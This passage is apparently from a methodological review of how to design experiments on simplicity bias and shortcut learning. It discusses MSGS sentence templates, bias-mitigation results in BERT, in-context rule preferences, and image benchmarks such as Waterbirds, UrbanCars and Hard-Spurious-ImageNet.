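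| Training runs | Seeds | Result that would undermine the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment with SGD | 10 | Networks follow the digit on less than half of new conflict examples |
| Digits drawn at random | 5 | Accuracy is 90% or lower, so the vehicle isn't the better predictor in practice |
| Digits and photographs both drawn at random | 3 | Accuracy is clearly above 50%, so processing reveals the label |
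| Digits with matched contrast and shifted positions | 5 | The preference disappears |
| 0 with trucks and 1 with cars | 5 | The preference disappears or reverses |
| 4 with airplanes and 9 with ships | 5 | The preference disappears |
| SGD at three other learning rates, Adam at four | 3 each | Networks follow the vehicle at a setting with equal or better validation accuracy |

This makes 54 runs. The eight runs with random digits, or with both halves random, should come first, because a bad result in either group would make the others hard to interpret. A separate digit control is unnecessary if the main networks follow the digit, because that shows they have learned to read it.

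If the networks can't learn the vehicles from these photographs, the experiment doesn't show a preference. If the preference disappears when the contrast and positions change, it was real but depended on availability. If it disappears with 4s and 9s, it may depend on how easy the digits are to tell apart, which would fit a simplicity bias but limit the claim to large differences in complexity. If it disappears at a higher learning rate, the designer should train ten networks at that rate and limit the conclusion to the settings where the preference remains.

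## Applying the design to text and natural photographs

That plan works because the designer can swap a digit without changing the photograph. Sentences are harder to divide because changing one word may alter the grammar, meaning and length together. Designers of text experiments therefore use templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words, to vary two properties independently.

### A surface cue against a grammatical rule

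*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of this kind called MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set). The invented sentences below follow its design. The core feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the shortcut is whether the sentence contains "the".

| Use | Sentence | Label (main verb in "-ing") | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
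| Training | The cat that ate a mouse was purring. | 1 | Yes |
| Training | A cat that was eating a mouse purred. | 0 | No |
| Added conflict examples | A cat that ate a mouse was purring. | 1 | No |
| Added conflict examples | The cat that was eating a mouse purred. | 0 | Yes |
| Separating test | A cat was purring while a dog slept. | 1 | No |
| Separating test | The cat purred while a dog was sleeping. | 0 | Yes |
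| Template check | The cat was purring while a dog slept. | 1 | Yes |
| Template check | A cat purred while a dog was sleeping. | 0 | No |

Every sentence has one verb in "-ing", so detecting that ending anywhere in the sentence doesn't help. But a model could still fit the training pair by checking the main verb, detecting "the", or checking whether the last word ends in "-ing". The last four sentences use a new template in which the main verb comes early. A model that relies on "the" gets the separating test wrong and the template check right, while one that relies on the last word gets all four sentences wrong. Without the template check, the two models would look the same.

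In these sentences, "the" only ever appears as the first word, so the results can't show whether a model uses its presence or its position. MSGS treats these as separate features. It pairs five surface features with four grammatical ones to make 20 ambiguous tasks of 50,000 sentences each, and adds a control task for each of the nine features. For features that depend on knowing particular words, such as irregular past tenses, the training and test sentences use different words, so a model can't succeed just by memorising a list.

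Warstadt and colleagues score the separating test with the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels. A score of 1 means the model follows the grammar, and −1 means it follows the surface cue. If the two labels are equally common and the model errs equally often on each, the score is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. A score near 0 may mean only that the model can't handle the new template, which is another reason for the template check.

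They also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with conflict examples labelled according to the grammatical feature. At 1%, the surface cue predicts the correct label for 99% of the sentences and the grammatical feature does so for all of them. A training set of 10,000 sentences then contains only 100 exceptions, few enough for a large model to memorise.

The team trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, on between 1 million and 1 billion words of text. They then fine-tuned each one, or trained it further, on the MSGS tasks. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features in the control tasks, but they strongly tended to use the surface cue when either feature would solve the task. The public RoBERTa-base model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, had the strongest tendency to use the grammatical feature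 and needed few or no conflict examples to do so reliably. The amount of text may not fully explain this difference, because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages that the smaller training sets left out.

### Why pretraining changes the question

For a network with random weights, finding the main verb of a sentence is much harder than finding the word "the". A pretrained language model may have already learned most of what it needs to find the verb. If it then relies on grammar rather than on the word "the", it has not necessarily overcome a simplicity bias, because the grammatical feature may have become easy for it to extract.

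In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues studied how much different features influence a fine-tuned model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises their finding that a feature's influence can be predicted from how extractable it is after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. Extractability is close to availability as measured on the pretrained network, and the conflict examples in MSGS are a form of evidence. The 2023 paper reports that training a language model by rewarding its outputs also favours the more extractable feature.

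This is compatible with MSGS, where models could learn the grammar but did not use it, because passing a control task shows only that a feature is learnable. A model might need 50 examples to reach 99% on the control for the word cue and 2,000 to reach 99% on the control for the grammatical rule. The designer should therefore compare how quickly the pretrained model learns each feature, not only its final accuracy. Prequential coding allows this comparison if every network in the calculation starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

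*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) connects this issue to the work of Shah and colleagues, conjecturing that language models trained from scratch rely on misleading words because of simplicity bias. It argues from a simplified case with two features that learning to predict hidden words makes a model more robust to misleading ones. As with images, a designer who wants to study simplicity bias itself should include a model trained from random weights.

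### Removing one cue can strengthen another

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) puts two shortcuts in each of six tasks. In one task, the model reads two almost identical sentences and has to classify the words that differ as synonyms or antonyms. The first shortcut is a verb elsewhere in the sentences, which becomes "like" in some synonym pairs and "love" in some antonym pairs, and stays "hate" in neutral examples. The second is an added opening phrase, which is the same in both sentences for synonyms and different for antonyms.

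Giving each label its own version of the cue keeps the cue's absence from being informative. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes a simpler recipe, which puts "!!" in 25% of the examples of a three-label task and makes 90% of those examples "neutral". If the three labels are equally common, 22.5% of all examples are neutral and contain the mark. Only 14% of the examples without the mark are then neutral, compared with 33% overall, so a model can also learn from the mark's absence.

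That paper also distinguishes marks like "!!", which are irrelevant to the answer, from words like "not", which matter but whose effect depends on context. The designer can insert or delete "!!" freely, but deleting "not" may change the correct label. Cues like "not" are more realistic but give the designer less control.

Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, and applied three methods meant to stop it from using the first cue. The table shows the effect of one method, which gives less weight to training examples that the first cue predicts correctly. For either cue, 50% means that the cue did not influence the answers.

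| Task | Follows the targeted cue | Follows the other cue | Accuracy on unbiased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonym or antonym | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logical inference | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100% → 99.7% |
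| Resolve a pronoun | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

In most tasks, the model had switched to the second cue, so a test of the targeted cue alone would wrongly suggest that the method had worked. The model never learned the divisibility and pronoun tasks, so removing its shortcuts could not help. The logical inference result is more surprising, because the model could do that task almost perfectly but still followed the second cue when it was present.

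The switch did not always happen. Another method, confidence regularisation, slightly reduced reliance on the second cue in three of the six tasks, though it often removed less of the first cue's influence.

### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

The same design works without training, because a large language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave models strings of bits whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. For example, 11010 gets the label 1 under either rule. The rules disagree on 10110, where the first bit is 1 but the majority is 0. When the rules disagreed, the models consistently followed the first bit.

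The paper explains this as Bayesian reasoning, in which a model weighs how well each rule fits the examples against the rule's complexity. But models may also favor the simple rule because it lets them copy a bit from the input. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that language models sometimes copy words from the examples instead of working out the task. Changing the simple rule to "give the opposite of the first bit" would keep it short but make copying useless.

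The 2025 paper on length also lists preferences for the most common label, the most recent examples and common words. A designer who uses prompts should therefore balance the labels, shuffle the order of the examples and swap the label words between classes. Even then, the model may have preferences from pretraining that have little to do with simplicity. For example, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that GPT-3 tended to treat number labels as marking a text's sentiment instead of its topic.

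*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) returned to fine-tuning with larger models, the OLMo-2 series of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its 21,606 training examples used facts from Wikipedia and tied sentence structures to subject areas. The results suggested that the models had learned the link between structure and subject. One test changed the structure of the prompts but kept their meaning. A fall in accuracy on these prompts could mean that the models relied on structure, but unfamiliar wording could also cause it. Using a familiar structure with a subject area it was not tied to in training is a better test, because only the combination is new.

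Ordinary text lacks even a list of the competing features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model could predict the same passage from a memorised phrase, a grammatical pattern, the style or the topic. Its method trains a small model briefly, identifies difficult examples by their loss, and repeats those more often in the main training. This lowered the loss on new text. Simplicity bias could explain the improvement, but the repeated examples may just have been more informative, and there is no conflict test to distinguish the two explanations.

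### Birds, faces and their backgrounds

Waterbirds gives researchers some of the control they have with joined images, because a program pastes cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 Waterbirds images. They held the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on congruent images and fell on conflict images.

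The optimal classifier would have changed much less. With a 95% predictive background and independent errors, it would still give the bird's class odds of about 5 to 1 on a conflict image, and it would predict that class until the background's predictivity passed 99%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the networks used the background more than its predictivity justified.

As with the vehicles in the joined images, the bird's predictivity in practice may be well below the nominal 99%, especially with only 1,200 training photographs. A control with random backgrounds would measure the actual predictivity.

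Hermann and colleagues also infer from the networks' excess reliance that the background is more available than the bird. Used as an explanation, that would be circular. Their next experiments avoid the problem, because they chose changes that should make the background less available and then checked whether reliance fell. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change:

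- They scaled the bird from 5% to 95% of its possible size.
- They divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid, with the bird in the middle, and removed between one and eight of the surrounding cells.
- They turned the background grey, blurred it, or added one of two kinds of noise.

Accuracy on conflict images rose when the bird was larger and when the background was grey, blurred, noisy or partly missing. The background's predictivity also mattered, but it couldn't explain all the differences. Training only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet produced similar effects, although pretraining helped overall.

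These are the closest equivalents in photographs to changing the amplification of a Gaussian latent, and they fit the vector results well. The control is weaker, though, because removing eight cells of a background also removes information about whether it shows land or water, whereas amplifying a latent leaves the optimal answers unchanged. The designer may have matched the background to the label in 95% of images, but a network may be able to identify the background in far fewer. To separate the two effects, the designer would have to train a network on the altered backgrounds alone and measure how well it classifies them. Scaling up the bird has a further problem, because it makes the bird more visible and also hides more of the background.

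Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern with faces from CelebA, using "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the other. The designer can only choose which photographs to include, so smiling and unsmiling faces may also differ in age, pose or lighting. The people who judged attractiveness may also have been influenced by the smile, in which case the two features aren't separate even in principle.

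### Several shortcuts in one photograph

Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts together. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object independently match the label, each in 95% of training images.

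| Cues that match the label | Share of training images | Test accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 28.4% |

In the remaining 90.25% of training images, both cues match. The accuracies are 97.6% minus the reported drops, where 97.6% is the average accuracy on test images with the same mix as the training set. One misleading cue lowered accuracy by 15.3 or 11.2 points, but two together lowered it by 69.2, far more than the sum. This is roughly the pattern expected if the network's prediction were a majority vote among the car, the background and the object, which would score 100% with one misleading cue and 0% with two. A designer who tests one shortcut while the other still helps will therefore overestimate how much the network relies on the car.

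As in the text tasks, reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues trained with a method that gives more weight to poorly classified groups, and they defined the groups by background only. The drop from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

The network also learned the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, each figure was about 71%. If a method uses an early version of the network to identify the shortcut, the result will therefore depend on how long that version was trained.

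UrbanCars gives exact control over how often each cue appears, but no measure of complexity ranks the three features. The rarest combination also appears in only 20 of the 8,000 training images.

Li and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet as well. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The rise is good evidence that the network uses the watermark to recognise cartons. Much of the overall fall probably came from the watermark covering or disturbing the picture rather than making the network predict "carton", because the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points.

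### Controlling the size and position of an object

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, looked at whether reliance on the background depends on how large the object is and where it appears. They made Hard-Spurious-ImageNet as follows:

1. Cut the object out of an ImageNet photograph, using the rectangle that marks its position.
2. Fill the hole with a program that paints in a plausible background.
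3. Resize the object to 56, 84 or 112 pixels square, which covers 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the image.
4. Place it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one.

The table gives a pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy on objects in the centre. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 80.2%.

| Object size | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
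| 112 pixels | 72.4% | 55.9% | 16.6 points |
| 56 pixels | 45.8% | 11.8% | 34.0 points |

Moving a small object on a random background to the corner lowered accuracy further, to 6.8%. Position mattered less than size in most comparisons.

Shrinking an object also removes detail, so the network might have relied on the background because it could no longer recognise the object. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all the combinations. Its accuracy on the small central objects rose to 62.3% with their own backgrounds and 54.6% with random ones. The small objects therefore kept enough detail to be recognised much more accurately, and the original network's low scores came largely from its earlier training.

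The designer controls size and position here, but doesn't know how well each background predicted its class in the original photographs. The cut-out rectangles also include some of the original background, and any object without an ImageNet bounding box stays in the background.

### Low frequencies in texture tasks

Şirin and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find the 2020 failure in natural images, using tissue scans and images of fabrics and terrain. As described earlier, removing the slowly varying parts of these images made networks more accurate on ordinary test data.

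In one study, researchers convert each image into components that vary at different rates, set the slowest-varying ones to zero, and convert the result back into an image. They train a new network at each level of removal. To see what a network uses, they remove one component at a time from the test images and record how far accuracy falls. On terrain photographs, the slowest component alone accounted for 28% of this measure, and for 47% when they reduced the images to a quarter of their original width.

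On tissue scans, removing slow components raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 88%. Fog, which mostly alters slow components, had lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%, and removing those components from the images raised accuracy by up to 40%.

Some of the gain may come from greater availability, because the researchers divided the images by the standard deviation of the altered training set. If the removed components held 90% of the variance, this would make the remaining texture about three times stronger. The designer could test this explanation by strengthening the texture by the same factor without removing anything.

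Large pretrained models gave mixed results. Removing slow components improved DINOv2 by up to 1.5% on terrain and at first left its larger successor, DINOv3, about the same. It sharply lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Şirin and colleagues interpret CLIP's fall as a heavy bias towards slow components. But they trained only a new last layer, so the rest of CLIP processed images unlike those it had learned from, which could lower accuracy without any such bias.

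### From constructed data to natural data

In 2020, reviewers pressed Shah and colleagues on how far their results applied to real data. Shah and colleagues agreed to state explicitly that their findings held for the slab data and the joined images they had proposed. They also described simplicity bias as one of several contributors to poor performance on new data.

The argument for the datasets' wider relevance was that they copy a pattern other researchers had already found in practice. Language models had used grammatical cues where people would use meaning, and image networks had used statistical regularities where people would recognise objects. These findings are a good reason to expect similar failures elsewhere, but they can't show that simplicity causes them. For example, grass differs from a cow in area, position and regularity as well as in complexity, so any of these differences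 could explain why a network relies on the grass to identify the cow.

The best-supported prediction is that making a feature easier to extract increases a network's reliance on it. It held for vectors, for coloured circles and squares, and for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The prediction that a preference for simple features can lower accuracy on ordinary test data has weaker support, because the texture results have another possible explanation.

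Exclusive reliance on one feature has not carried over to photographs in the same way. The network trained on UrbanCars used the car, the background and the object together. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the UrbanCars shortcuts were wrong in 5% of images, while both features in the original joined images were always right. Still, a designer shouldn't expect a single feature to dominate in photographs.

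None of these photograph studies measured the complexity of each feature beforehand to predict which one a network would rely on. Pasted images make such a test possible. A designer could estimate the description lengths of the birds and the backgrounds separately, calculate the training set size at which networks should switch from one to the other, and then train networks on images that contain both. If the switch came at about the predicted size for several pairs of natural features, that would be much better evidence than another example of a network relying on the background.
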